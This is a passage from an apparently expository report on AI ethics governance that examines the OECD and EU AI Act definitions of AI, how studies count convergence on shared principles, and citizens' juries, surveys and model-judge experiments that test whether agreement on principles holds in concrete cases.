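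An understanding between the two leading AI powers could still matter more than 45 endorsements from other countries. Each has a strong interest in what the other does, and private talks may be the only place they can discuss it frankly. But unless they publish the agreement, nobody else could check a later accusation that one of them had broken it.

### From the OECD's definition to the EU's AI Act

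Defenders of weak declarations argue that these texts give governments a shared vocabulary and can lead to stronger rules later. The military summits offer some support for this. The Netherlands and South Korea went on to sponsor UN General Assembly resolutions on military AI in 2024 and 2025, which brought ideas from the summits to a much larger group of countries. But those resolutions are not binding either.

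The OECD's definition of an AI system has become part of binding law. The OECD reports that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights both adopted the November 2023 version. The table shows how the main parts of the definition changed.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's objectives | Defined by humans | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
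| Its outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Also "content" | Also "content" |
| What it can influence | Real or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments | Physical or virtual environments |
| Adapting after deployment | Not mentioned | Varies between systems | Possible but not required |

These details matter legally because software outside the definition is also outside the Act's rules for AI systems. Both the 2023 definition and the Act cover a system that "infers" from its input how to produce an output. If a bank's software rejects every loan applicant who earns less than £20,000 because an employee wrote that rule, it infers nothing and is probably not an AI system. If the bank instead trains a model on past repayments to predict which applicants are risky, the model probably is one. The addition of "content" made it clear that the definition covers systems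 that generate text and images.

The OECD's new definition and the EU's AI Act may have influenced each other. The OECD's committee approved the definition on 16 October 2023 and its council adopted it on 8 November, while EU legislators were still negotiating the Act. Many EU governments are also OECD members, so they helped write both texts and had a good reason to make them match. The OECD text must still have made it easier for legislators to agree on a definition, because the United States, Japan and others had already accepted it.

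A definition is also easier to put into law than a principle, because governments can agree on what an AI system is while disagreeing about how to regulate it. The OECD found that Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye had drawn on its principles in their national AI strategies, but we don't know what those strategies would have contained without them. Adherents told the OECD that their main problem in applying the principles was turning such broad statements into practical measures.

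## Comparing documents: what shared principles show

Governments that endorse a summit declaration all agree to the same text. Researchers have also looked for agreement among issuers who never negotiated with each other, by comparing the lists that companies, governments and campaigners published separately. When the same principles keep appearing, researchers call it convergence. The result depends heavily on how they count, and the lists are less independent than they look, so convergence doesn't necessarily show a worldwide consensus that formed without coordination.

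In the best-known comparison, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents and reported an emerging global convergence on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. They also found that issuers differed a good deal over what these principles meant.

### How researchers count principles

No database of AI principles existed, so Jobin and colleagues built their own collection. They took 27 documents from four online directories and 28 from Google searches, found another 17 by following citations, and added 12 recent publications. They stopped collecting in April 2019, a month before ministers adopted the OECD Recommendation.

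Jobin and colleagues next coded the documents, attaching a short label to each relevant passage. For example, a researcher might attach the label "explainability" to a passage that asks banks to explain why they refuse loans. The team attached 3,457 labels, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. They then grouped similar labels under 11 broader headings and counted how many documents had passages under each.

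In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, Ienca and Vayena (2020) used the same 11 headings for a larger comparison commissioned by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

| Heading | 84 documents, 2019 | 116 documents, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) |
| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) |
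| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) |
| Beneficence | 41 (49%) | 58 (50%) |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 (40%) | 48 (41%) |
| Trust | 28 (33%) | 41 (35%) |
| Sustainability | 14 (17%) | 20 (17%) |
| Dignity | 13 (15%) | 20 (17%) |
| Solidarity | 6 (7%) | 10 (9%) |

No principle appears in every document in either collection. The percentages are very similar, but this only weakly confirms the 2019 result, because Ienca and Vayena used the earlier collection as one of their sources. The rise in the percentage for privacy isn't good evidence of a trend either, since they changed the rules for inclusion and left out documents from intergovernmental organisations.

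These counts also don't reflect how much an issuer wrote about a principle. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 documents, including a 75-word list from Microsoft and a 108,092-word report from the engineering association IEEE. Both get one mark for privacy. Hagendorff generally required at least a paragraph on a subject before giving a mark, but waived this for documents that consist only of brief mentions.

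The results also depend on the reader's judgement. Hagendorff concluded that none of the 21 documents discusses existential threats, yet one of them, the Asilomar list, includes a call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks". Automated counting can instead find too much. To compare regions, Ienca and Vayena used software that treated a theme as present if a single keyword matched. Their codes for justice include "challenge", meaning the right to challenge a decision. If the software searched for the bare word, it would have counted a document that called climate change a challenge as mentioning justice.

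### Eight demands under the heading of transparency

Transparency has the highest count in both studies, and the heading includes explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing". Ryan and Stahl (2021), in *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users*, went back to the documents to find out what organisations would have to do to follow them. The table gives one example for each of the eight labels they used.

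| Label | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Be open about why it uses AI and what harm could result |
| Explainability | Record how the system makes decisions, so that auditors can reproduce them |
| Explicability | Be able to trace data back to where and how someone collected it |
| Understandability | Make sure that people can comprehend what the system does |
| Interpretability | Reconsider using opaque systems in areas such as health care and criminal justice |
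| Communication | Tell people about possible flaws without using jargon |
| Disclosure | Let outsiders analyse the system independently |
| Showing | Make it clear to users that they are dealing with AI |

An insurer could tell customers that AI handles their claims, describe the system's flaws in plain language, and still refuse to let outsiders examine it. A document that asks companies only to notify customers counts the same for transparency as one that asks them to allow outside examination. If eight documents each made a different demand of this kind, a researcher would report 100 per cent agreement on transparency, even though each demand appeared in only one document.

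Hagendorff's table allows a check on real documents because it separates "transparency, openness" from "explainability, interpretability". Openness appears in 15 of his 21 documents and explainability in 10. Three of those 10 have no mark for openness: the European framework AI4People and the lists from IBM and the Information Technology Industry Council. A merged heading would therefore cover 18 documents (86 per cent), almost exactly the share that Jobin and colleagues found for transparency, though only 7 (33 per cent) mention both openness and explainability.

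The differences also partly follow the issuers' interests. Jobin and colleagues found that companies mostly proposed technical ways to make AI transparent, while data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits. Each group seems to prefer the version it is best placed to carry out. A company that develops a tool for explaining its model's outputs and a regulator that wants to inspect the model can both say they support transparency, but they could easily end up in a dispute about it.

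Researchers have to merge some principles to compare documents. A researcher who treated "explainable" and "understandable" as separate principles would find almost no agreement, which would be misleading too. The best solution is probably to publish the counts both before and after merging.

### How the 84 documents disagree

Jobin and colleagues found four kinds of divergence, which affect all 11 headings.

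- **What a principle means.** Some documents treat justice mainly as the absence of bias. Others ask for a right to challenge decisions, or for a fair distribution of the benefits of AI.
- **Why it matters.** Issuers support transparency because it could reduce harm, help with legal compliance, build trust or strengthen democracy.
- **Whom and what it applies to.** Documents variously hold developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry responsible for what AI does. They even differ on whether an AI system could itself be accountable in the way a person is.
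- **How to put it into practice.** Some issuers want larger and more varied datasets in order to reduce bias, and others want people to have more control over their data, which could make such datasets harder to collect.

Some of these differences are more serious than others. Two issuers who want outside audits for different reasons still agree on audits, and their agreement may be more robust because it doesn't depend on one argument. But two issuers who both endorse transparency may agree on very little if they disagree about what it requires.

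A single heading sometimes contains opposite views. Most of the documents under "trust" call for more trust in AI or its developers, but one warns against trusting AI too much. Privacy also covers different concerns. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2018 Chinese white paper which says that AI can obtain more information about people than they consented to share. An Indian government paper calls for the public to learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent. Both discuss privacy, but counting them as two endorsements of it would tell us very little.

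### How many documents contain all five principles

Convergence on five principles does not establish that most documents contain all five. Of the 84 documents, 11 omit transparency, 16 omit justice, 24 omit non-maleficence, 24 omit responsibility, and 37 omit privacy. With 112 omissions in total, every document could lack at least one of the five. It is also possible that all 47 documents that mention privacy contain the other four.

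If each principle appeared independently of the others, we could multiply the shares:

73/84 × 68/84 × 60/84 × 60/84 × 47/84 ≈ 0.20

About 17 documents would then contain all five principles. Jobin and colleagues published a list of the documents but not a table of which principles each one contains, so readers can't work out the actual number from the paper.

Hagendorff did publish such a table. His closest equivalents to the five are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy, and 8 of his 21 documents are marked for all five: the EU expert group's guidelines, the Beijing AI Principles, the OECD Recommendation, the Asilomar list, the Montréal Declaration, Microsoft's list and two versions of the IEEE report. (The true number may be nine, because the privacy row has one mark fewer than its stated total.) If the principles appeared independently of one another, we would expect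 five or six such documents. The principles therefore seem to appear together slightly more often than they would by chance, but most of the documents lack at least one.

The results were quite different in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in which Fjeld and colleagues compared 36 prominent documents. According to Corrêa and colleagues, Fjeld's team found fairness in all 36, privacy and accountability each in 97 per cent, transparency in 94 per cent and safety in 81 per cent. That is only about 11 omissions in total, so at least 25 of the documents must contain all five principles.

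| Comparison | Fewest documents that could contain all five | Number if independent | Most that could | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | 0 | 17 | 47 | Not published |
| Ienca and Vayena, 116 documents | 0 | 27 | 74 | Not published |
| Hagendorff, 21 documents | 0 | 5 or 6 | 15 | 8 or 9 |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | 25 | 26 | 29 | Between 25 and 29 |

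Fjeld and colleagues used broad themes, each covering several related principles, and left out documents about a single application such as face recognition. Both choices make it easier to find overlap. The second also seems reasonable, because a document can omit a principle without rejecting it. The Toronto Declaration, one of the 84 documents in the 2019 study, deals with discrimination. If it left out safety, that would reflect its subject rather than an opinion of safety. The low overlap in the larger collections is therefore weak evidence of disagreement, just as a high count is weak evidence of agreement.

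### What later comparisons changed

The counts from 2019 and 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. They predate UNESCO's recommendation and the widespread use of chatbots, and they cover a burst of publishing that had already peaked. Corrêa and colleagues later assembled 200 documents from 37 countries, 61 of them from 2018.

They sorted the contents under 17 headings instead of 11. Some of these, such as children's rights, labour rights, intellectual property and truthfulness, had no heading of their own in the earlier studies. But they combined beneficence and non-maleficence, which Jobin and colleagues had kept separate. They acknowledge that the choice of categories was subjective. One member of the team reviewed all 200 documents in the second phase to keep the categorisation consistent, but this makes the results depend heavily on one person's judgement.

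The most common principles barely changed. Roche, Wall and Lewis (2022), in *Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives*, give the top five from the 200-document study as transparency, reliability, accountability, privacy and fairness. But *Worldwide AI ethics*, the journal version of the study, reports that transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014 and ranked first by 2018. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that scandals and accidents, such as an Uber self-driving car killing a pedestrian in 2018, may have influenced such changes. Issuers may also have been copying each other. In either case, the principles that seemed universal in 2019 partly reflected when the documents were written.

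For anyone checking a claim of consensus, the study's most useful contribution is probably its public dataset, which other researchers can filter and count in their own way. The study also shows that only 111 of the 200 documents define AI or the other technology they discuss.

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes further comparisons of 47 and 70 documents. The researchers who compared the 47 concentrated on four principles chosen in advance. This is a sensible way to study those four, but it can't show whether issuers agree on anything else.

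*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) compares frameworks from the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE. It reports a correlation of 0.85 between privacy and fairness, so frameworks that emphasise one tend to emphasise the other. It also reports that mentions of fairness rose 45 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Longer documents could explain both results, since they tend to mention everything more often.

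### Measuring similarity of meaning by computer

Researchers can avoid some of the problems with headings by using software to compare the texts directly. In a method called semantic textual similarity, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and sentences with related meanings get similar numbers. The researchers then measure how close the embeddings are and combine the results into a score for each pair of documents. This method can detect that "explain the decision" and "give reasons for the outcome" are related even though they share hardly any words.

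*Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics and the European Union* (2026) uses this method to compare the EU's AI Act with three ethical theories: virtue ethics, deontology (focused on duties) and consequentialism (focused on outcomes). Someone could use the same method to compare lists of principles with each other, though this study does not. It treats a high score as a sign of association, not a direct measure of whether a theory shaped the law.

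A comparison of principles would need the same caution. "Regulators should be able to inspect every AI system" and "Regulators should not be able to inspect every AI system" cover the same subject in nearly the same words, so they could easily get a high similarity score. The method would help researchers find passages on the same topic, but a person would still have to read them to tell whether the issuers agree. It may be better suited to finding copied text, since copies have similar wording.

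### How separate the documents are

The documents in these studies are connected in several ways that make their agreement weaker evidence. If 84 strangers describe a car accident in the same way, their agreement is strong evidence of what happened, but it is much weaker if most of them read about the accident in the same newspaper.

Some of the documents come from the same issuer. The collection of 84 contains three reports from the AI Now Institute and two documents each from Microsoft, IBM, Intel, the IEEE and the US National Science and Technology Council. These six organisations account for 13 of the documents. Hagendorff's 21 documents include the same three AI Now reports and two versions of the IEEE document. Keeping only the latest from each of these two issuers would leave 18 documents, of which 7 contain all five principles. That is 39 per cent, compared with 38 per cent of the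 full 21, so repeated issuers make little difference to this result.

Documents from different issuers can also share authors. Luciano Floridi was the lead author of the AI4People framework and a member of the EU expert group, and the 84 documents include both the framework and the expert group's document. OpenAI published one of the 84, its charter, and contributed to another, a joint report on the malicious use of AI.

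Other lists build on earlier ones. The G20's principles drew largely on the OECD's, as Science|Business' *Who should write the rules for AI* notes, and the Asilomar organisers began with existing reports. Hagendorff left out a book on AI ethics codes because, in his view, it merely repeated the Asilomar principles. Adopting an earlier principle after careful thought adds some support for it, but much less than arriving at it independently.

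Borrowing also happens between countries. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined Chinese academic papers on the ethics of AI and found 110 that cited guidelines. Of these, 40 cited the EU expert group's guidelines, 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and 21 cited the Chinese government's governance principles. These are papers rather than lists of principles, but they suggest that Chinese and European ideas about AI ethics did not develop separately.

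A standard formula gives an idea of how much such connections matter. If *n* documents have an average correlation of *r* with one another, they provide about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent documents. A correlation of 0 means that the content of one document gives no clue to the content of another, and 1 means that they are all copies. With 84 documents and a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives 84 / 9.3, or about nine. We don't know the real correlation, so nine is only an illustration, but even modest borrowing can greatly reduce the weight of a large count.

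The comparisons also overlap in the documents they cover. Ryan and Stahl took 82 of their 91 documents from Jobin and colleagues. The 47-document study combined three earlier collections, according to Roche and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues started with two public inventories, one of which grew out of *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2018), a project that originally gathered 27 lists. Several studies that report the same five principles are therefore partly reporting on the same documents.

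### Missing regions and languages

Jobin and colleagues could read English, German, French, Italian and Greek. Of their 84 documents, 34 came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none came from an individual African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues had a larger collection and added Portuguese and Spanish, but found only one African document and seven from Latin America. Their collection also included eleven Chinese documents and one Indian document.

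Corrêa and colleagues suspect that much of the discussion of AI ethics in underrepresented countries takes a form their method wasn't designed to find. They point out that 17 of the African Union's 55 members have data protection laws, which a search for "AI principles" would miss.

Roche and colleagues conclude that the apparent consensus comes largely from documents written in the Global North (roughly, the richer countries of Europe and North America), and that other ethical traditions are mostly absent. If so, we can't tell whether people in the missing regions would reject the five principles, accept them, or accept them and add others they consider more important. The larger samples have not solved this problem, because researchers keep searching in similar languages and for similar kinds of document.

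### Miller's conditions for a consensus based on knowledge

Researchers may agree because they know something, but they may also agree because they share a bias or an interest, or because they all trust the same source. In *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that knowledge is likely to be the best explanation when the researchers mean the same things by their terms and share standards of evidence, when several different lines of evidence support the conclusion, and when the people who agree are socially diverse.

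He was writing about factual questions, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can know a moral principle is correct. But the conditions still help us judge whether issuers agree for good reasons or weaker ones.

The documents' greatest weakness is that they use the same words without a shared meaning. "Transparency" covers at least eight demands, and Jobin and colleagues found that issuers rarely defined responsibility and accountability. A researcher therefore has to establish what the issuers agree on before asking whether they are right.

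Different lines of evidence are harder to identify for a principle than for a scientific claim. The nearest equivalent may be different arguments for the same demand. For example, a patients' group might want hospitals to explain AI diagnoses out of respect for patients, doctors might want it to help them catch mistakes, and a court might need it to settle claims for damages. Different reasons in the documents could therefore count in favour of a consensus, but only where researchers can show that the demand is the same.

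The sources of these documents are diverse in some ways but not in others. Public bodies and companies, whose interests differ enough that they might not be expected to agree, issued similar numbers of the 84 documents. But only one came from a federation of trade unions, and the documents come from a narrow selection of countries. Women were 37 per cent of the named authors in Hagendorff's collection and 34 per cent in the 200-document study, though two-thirds of the documents in that study name no authors.

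Hagendorff also offers an explanation based on interests, observing that the most common principles, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, are those for which engineers have developed or could develop technical fixes. Companies may find it easier to promise fairness when they already sell software for measuring bias. This would help explain why solidarity and sustainability are so rare. But the causation could also run the other way, since engineers may have developed the tools because many people were already worried about bias and privacy.

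### A common core or a shared vocabulary

On the more favourable reading, the documents show real agreement, because governments, companies and campaigners with different aims keep raising the same few concerns. Hardly anyone publishes a principle in favour of secrecy or discrimination. Ienca and Vayena found that privacy and fairness varied least between the regions they compared. A common origin doesn't discredit these ideas either. More than half of the 116 documents in Ienca and Vayena's study refer explicitly to human rights, and borrowing from a well-tested tradition may be wiser than starting again.

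On the sceptical reading, the issuers mainly share a vocabulary. They have learned which words a respectable document on AI ethics should contain, and each uses them to describe the policies it already prefers. Ienca and Vayena give some support to both readings. They report growing agreement on five principles, but also say that the guidelines "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

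We can say what each reading would lead us to expect in the documents:

| Test | A common core predicts | A shared vocabulary predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Split each heading into specific demands | Some demands remain common | Most of the agreement disappears |
| Remove copies and lists based on earlier lists | The same principles remain common | The counts fall sharply |
| Look at issuers with little contact with the others | They express similar concerns in their own terms | They have different concerns until they adopt the standard list |
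| Compare what issuers ask of themselves | Many accept demands that are expensive for them | Each prefers demands that fall on somebody else |
| Look for priorities when principles conflict | Issuers rank them in similar ways | Issuers give no ranking, or different ones |

The evidence on these tests is thin and mixed. Explainability alone still appears in nearly half of Hagendorff's documents, so splitting that heading weakens the agreement but doesn't eliminate it. Other evidence suggests that the documents share a vocabulary more than they agree. Companies favour technical solutions while regulators favour audits, and Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should come first or how to resolve conflicts between them.

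Some shared principles may also be better evidence of agreement than others. Two issuers who both include "Tell people when they are dealing with AI" almost certainly agree on something, because the demand is specific, but two who both include "AI should be fair" may not. Researchers could start with Corrêa and colleagues' public data, split the headings into specific demands, and trace which documents copied those demands from others.

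## Testing whether agreement holds in concrete cases

Comparing documents can show that issuers favour the same principles, but not what they would do when two of those principles conflict. The most direct way to find out is to ask the endorsers to decide such a case.

### The specification test

An organiser takes two principles that everyone in a group has endorsed and finds a case where following one means partly giving up the other. Each person then says privately what should happen. If nearly everyone gives the same answer, their agreement covers that case. If they split, they agreed on the principles but not on how to apply them in that case.

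Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems that look for strokes on brain scans. The explainable system shows doctors all of its reasoning and misses 100 of every 1,000 strokes. The opaque system misses 50 and can't explain any of its results. Everyone on the hospital's ethics panel has endorsed "AI systems should explain their decisions" and "AI systems should be safe". The panel has to decide whether explanations are worth missing 50 more strokes in every 1,000, and neither principle helps with that.

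The organiser will learn more by asking each member how many extra strokes the opaque system would have to catch before they preferred it. A nurse might say 5, a patient 30 and a lawyer 80. These three agree whenever the difference is below 5 or above 80, and disagree in between. At 50, for example, the nurse and the patient would outvote the lawyer. The organiser can then report where the members agree, which is more useful than a pass or a fail.

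The result of such a test depends heavily on which cases are used, because an organiser who wants to announce a consensus can pick easy ones and a critic can pick ones that would divide any group. It would help to settle the cases before anyone answers and to let critics of the list choose some of them.

### Accuracy against explanation in two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a panel of ordinary people who hear evidence for several days and then answer a policy question. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues studied two such juries in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019 (*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). The organisers selected 18 jurors for each from 451 applicants, roughly matching the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. The jurors spent five days on the subject and received £500 each. An independent panel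 checked the materials for bias.

The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice decision involving the risk of reoffending. For each use they voted anonymously for one of three systems:

- System A is less accurate than a human expert, but people can trace all of its reasoning.
- System B is as accurate as an expert, and people know which factors matter but not how.
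- System C is more accurate than an expert and offers almost no explanation.

The last row of the table, calculated from the votes, gives the chance that two jurors picked at random chose the same system.

| Out of 36 jurors | Stroke | Kidney | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Chose B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| Chose C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Thought it very or fairly important that the person affected gets an explanation | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |
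| Chance that two jurors agree | 75% | 84% | 39% | 33% |

If the jurors had split into three equal groups, the figure would be 31 per cent, so they were divided almost as evenly as possible on criminal justice. They largely agreed on the two medical uses, favouring the system that explains least.

The kidney votes are themselves a small specification test. Thirteen jurors thought an explanation was at least fairly important, but only three chose a system that offered much explanation. So at least ten jurors valued explanations but gave them up for accuracy. One group of jurors reasoned, "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". Jurors put more weight on explanations in decisions about jobs and criminal justice, because a rejected applicant or an offender could learn from one and because the jurors were more worried about biased data.

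The overall figures for recruitment don't show that the two cities differed. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jurors split equally among the three systems. Both juries had the same materials, witnesses and facilitators. An organiser who defined consensus as 75 per cent agreement would have announced one in Coventry but not in Manchester.

The contrast between medicine and the other uses may be partly due to the witnesses. Jurors heard about the medical systems from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney, but about the others from recruiters and criminal justice experts. No rejected job applicant gave evidence. The organisers also assumed that accuracy and explanation conflict, and set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear. In practice, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, so choosing a system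 that can be explained doesn't always reduce accuracy.

Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that rules on explanation should differ between domains, and their findings informed guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. The juries are good evidence that a group can endorse explanation without wanting it in every domain. Thirty-six jurors are too few to estimate what share of the British public would agree.

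### Rating a principle alone and against another

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, put similar questions to 2,475 people across seven studies. They first asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that an AI system's decisions could be explained. A representative American sample gave an average rating of 3.70. In another sample, the average stayed above 3.7 even for systems that were right 90 per cent of the time.

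The researchers then asked 1,344 Americans to trade explanations against accuracy by placing a slider between an AI system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average, people leaned towards accuracy. They had rated explanations as more important when the stakes were high, but high stakes also made them more willing to give up explanations for accuracy, though only very slightly in this study, the largest. An organiser who had only the ratings could easily have predicted that high stakes would make people less willing to do so.

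Respondents disagreed a lot. The average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so many of them probably favoured explanation. The slider's wording also favoured accuracy, because a system that is "not at all accurate" is useless however good its explanations are. A hospital is more likely to face a choice between systems that are 90 and 95 per cent accurate.

Surveys often record whether professionals favour a principle, but not what they would sacrifice for it. Van der Veer and colleagues cite one in which 88 per cent of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

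### How the public and practitioners rank principles

A person who ranks privacy above fairness will presumably favour privacy when the two conflict, so rankings give some idea of where a group would split. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people who matched the US population, 755 online crowdworkers and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed inattentive respondents, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 people. They took most of the 12 values in the survey from published guidelines.

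Respondents first chose the five values they considered most important. Among the public, 76 per cent chose safety, and more than 60 per cent chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity. They also tended to rate the values as less important overall.

Respondents then chose between pairs of conflicting values at a clinic, a bank, a marketing company and a film streaming service. All three groups put safety ahead of both autonomy and transparency, and most respondents put privacy ahead of performance and fairness. These results suggest that agreement on principles can hold even when the principles conflict. But the public divided almost equally between fairness and performance. Across the groups, respondents tended to favour performance at the clinic and the streaming service,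 and fairness at the bank and the marketing company.

The gap between practitioners and the public may partly reflect how the practitioners were recruited. Jakesch and colleagues found 156 of the 175 through an open call on Twitter, and those who answered were more liberal than the other respondents. Liberals were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance. In a statistical model that accounted for politics, education and other characteristics, practitioners did not differ significantly from the public on that choice. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) adds that surveys of this kind reveal little about why people rank values as they do.

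Newer surveys suggest that rankings depend on what the AI system is for. In *AI Where It Matters* (2025), software developers chose five of eight principles for AI tools that they would use in their own work. Reliability and safety was chosen by 85 per cent, privacy and security by 77 per cent, and transparency by 72 per cent. Only 32 per cent chose fairness, and the same share chose inclusiveness, though Jakesch and colleagues' practitioners had been unusually keen on both. The difference may be that a coding assistant has fewer chances to treat people unfairly than a bank's lending system does. A low ranking also doesn't mean that developers rejected a principle, because everyone had to leave out three. One developer asked, "Surely all of them are important but at which stage?"

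However, context doesn't always matter. *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026) compares preferences about automated decisions in insurance, hiring, mortgages and prisons. Preferences differed significantly between settings for only two trade-offs, both between fairness and a kind of privacy. One of these concerned whether outsiders could infer the overall make-up of the training data. On that trade-off, preferences didn't differ significantly between insurance and mortgages, or between hiring and prisons. Results like these could help an organiser decide which cases a single rule might cover.

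Other recent surveys are less useful for this purpose. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares 76 practitioners with 212 members of the public on questions such as whether AI can be creative or conscious. The two groups could differ on all of these questions and still settle a conflict between principles in the same way. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) has a more suitable design. It tested 11 ethical attributes in an experiment where each participant considered only one type of AI (medical, financial or educational). Participants chose between systems with different attributes, so they couldn't call every attribute important.

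### When judges apply the same written specification

If short principles leave too much open, a longer specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec might help. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well the Model Spec worked in difficult cases.

Researchers used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. They collected answers from 12 models. They then gave OpenAI's Model Spec to three models from different companies (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked each to judge whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI models complied with it.

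Claude flagged a problem in 48.1 per cent of the answers, Gemini in 36.5 per cent and o3 in 35.5 per cent. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5 and 76.8 per cent of the time, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52 per cent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.42, meaning that their agreement was 42 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

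Many of the disputes were about what the text required. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the answer supplied one that was generally correct. The judge o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude rated it a violation of the requirement to be factually accurate because it left out two well-established theories. Two people who had both endorsed "AI should be factual" could disagree in the same way.

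The judges were models, though, so the study is at best indirect evidence about people. Models might misread a document that people would understand, or agree because they learned from similar data. But Zhang and colleagues themselves checked examples of the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than mistakes. They also designed the requests to be difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often about ordinary ones.

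The method would work just as well with people. An organiser could give twenty endorsers of a list the same thirty cases and calculate the same measure. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest looking for faults in the text where answers differ most. All five OpenAI models received a bad or ambiguous verdict in 9.7 per cent of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7 per cent of those where they differed least. Some of these cases exposed contradictions between principles.

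*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when a specification is contradictory or incomplete, the decision is left to the training algorithm and to annotators, the people who rate a model's answers. Annotators have a good deal of discretion, and the people who endorsed the text may never learn how the annotators used it.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Medicine has relied on a few broad principles for decades, and AI lists often resemble them. Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that they worked in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks:

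- **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health, and a fiduciary duty requires them to put the patient's interests first.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have inherited norms about what a good doctor does.
- **Proven methods.** Medicine has established ways to turn principles into practice.
- **Accountability.** Professional bodies and courts can hold doctors to account.

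People can specify a principle more easily when they share an aim, because they know what the principle is for. Two doctors who disagree about how much to tell a frightened patient can at least ask what would be best for her. The Prindle Institute's *High Theory and Ethical AI* explains that AI has no equivalent idea of a "good" developer. Mittelstadt argues that without a fiduciary relationship, users can't trust developers to act in their best interests when putting principles into practice.

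The citizens' juries fit this argument fairly well. Jurors agreed most on the two medical uses, where nearly everyone wants the patient to recover. On recruitment, they doubted that a job has a single best candidate, and thought that accuracy might help the recruitment company's reputation without helping applicants. Once the people involved wanted different things, the jurors no longer agreed on how to balance the principles. The different witnesses could also explain some of this pattern, so the juries offer only modest support for the argument.

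Defenders of principles reply that a split over a hard case shows that work remains, not that the principle has failed. Beauchamp, who wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* with James Childress, presents principles as general norms that people still have to work out in detail. This seems right, but it also means that issuers shouldn't present a list as a finished consensus.

*In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* makes a larger concession, that principles quickly run into trouble as a starting point for detailed rules. It finds more value in their influence on the culture of AI development. Medicine's norms and institutions also took a long time to develop, and shared principles might help the field of AI develop its own. That is possible, although Mittelstadt could fairly answer that someone still has to build the institutions.

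### Commissioners who agreed on cases

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw people agree in the opposite order. He worked for several years with the American commission that wrote the *Belmont Report*, and *Equity and Principles* (Toulmin, 1982) describes how its members reached their recommendations. Five of the eleven were scientists, and many onlookers expected the members to disagree widely.

The commissioners came close to agreement in almost every case, even on quite detailed recommendations. They took one difficult kind of case at a time, such as research on young children, and compared it with easier ones. When they did not fully agree, they knew exactly what they disagreed about. But their reasons differed. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones, and in Toulmin's words, "they could not agree why they agreed about it". He noticed that they were more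 certain of their shared judgements than of the principles that supposedly justified them.

Endorsers of AI lists tend to agree on the principles but disagree about cases. They may differ from the commissioners partly because of procedure, since the commissioners had to make recommendations about particular groups, while most AI groups only have to produce a list. An AI group could copy the commission's method. It might start with two easy cases: hardly anyone expects an explanation from a spam filter, but most people probably expect one from a system that refuses parole. Then it could move to harder cases between these, such as the stroke system.

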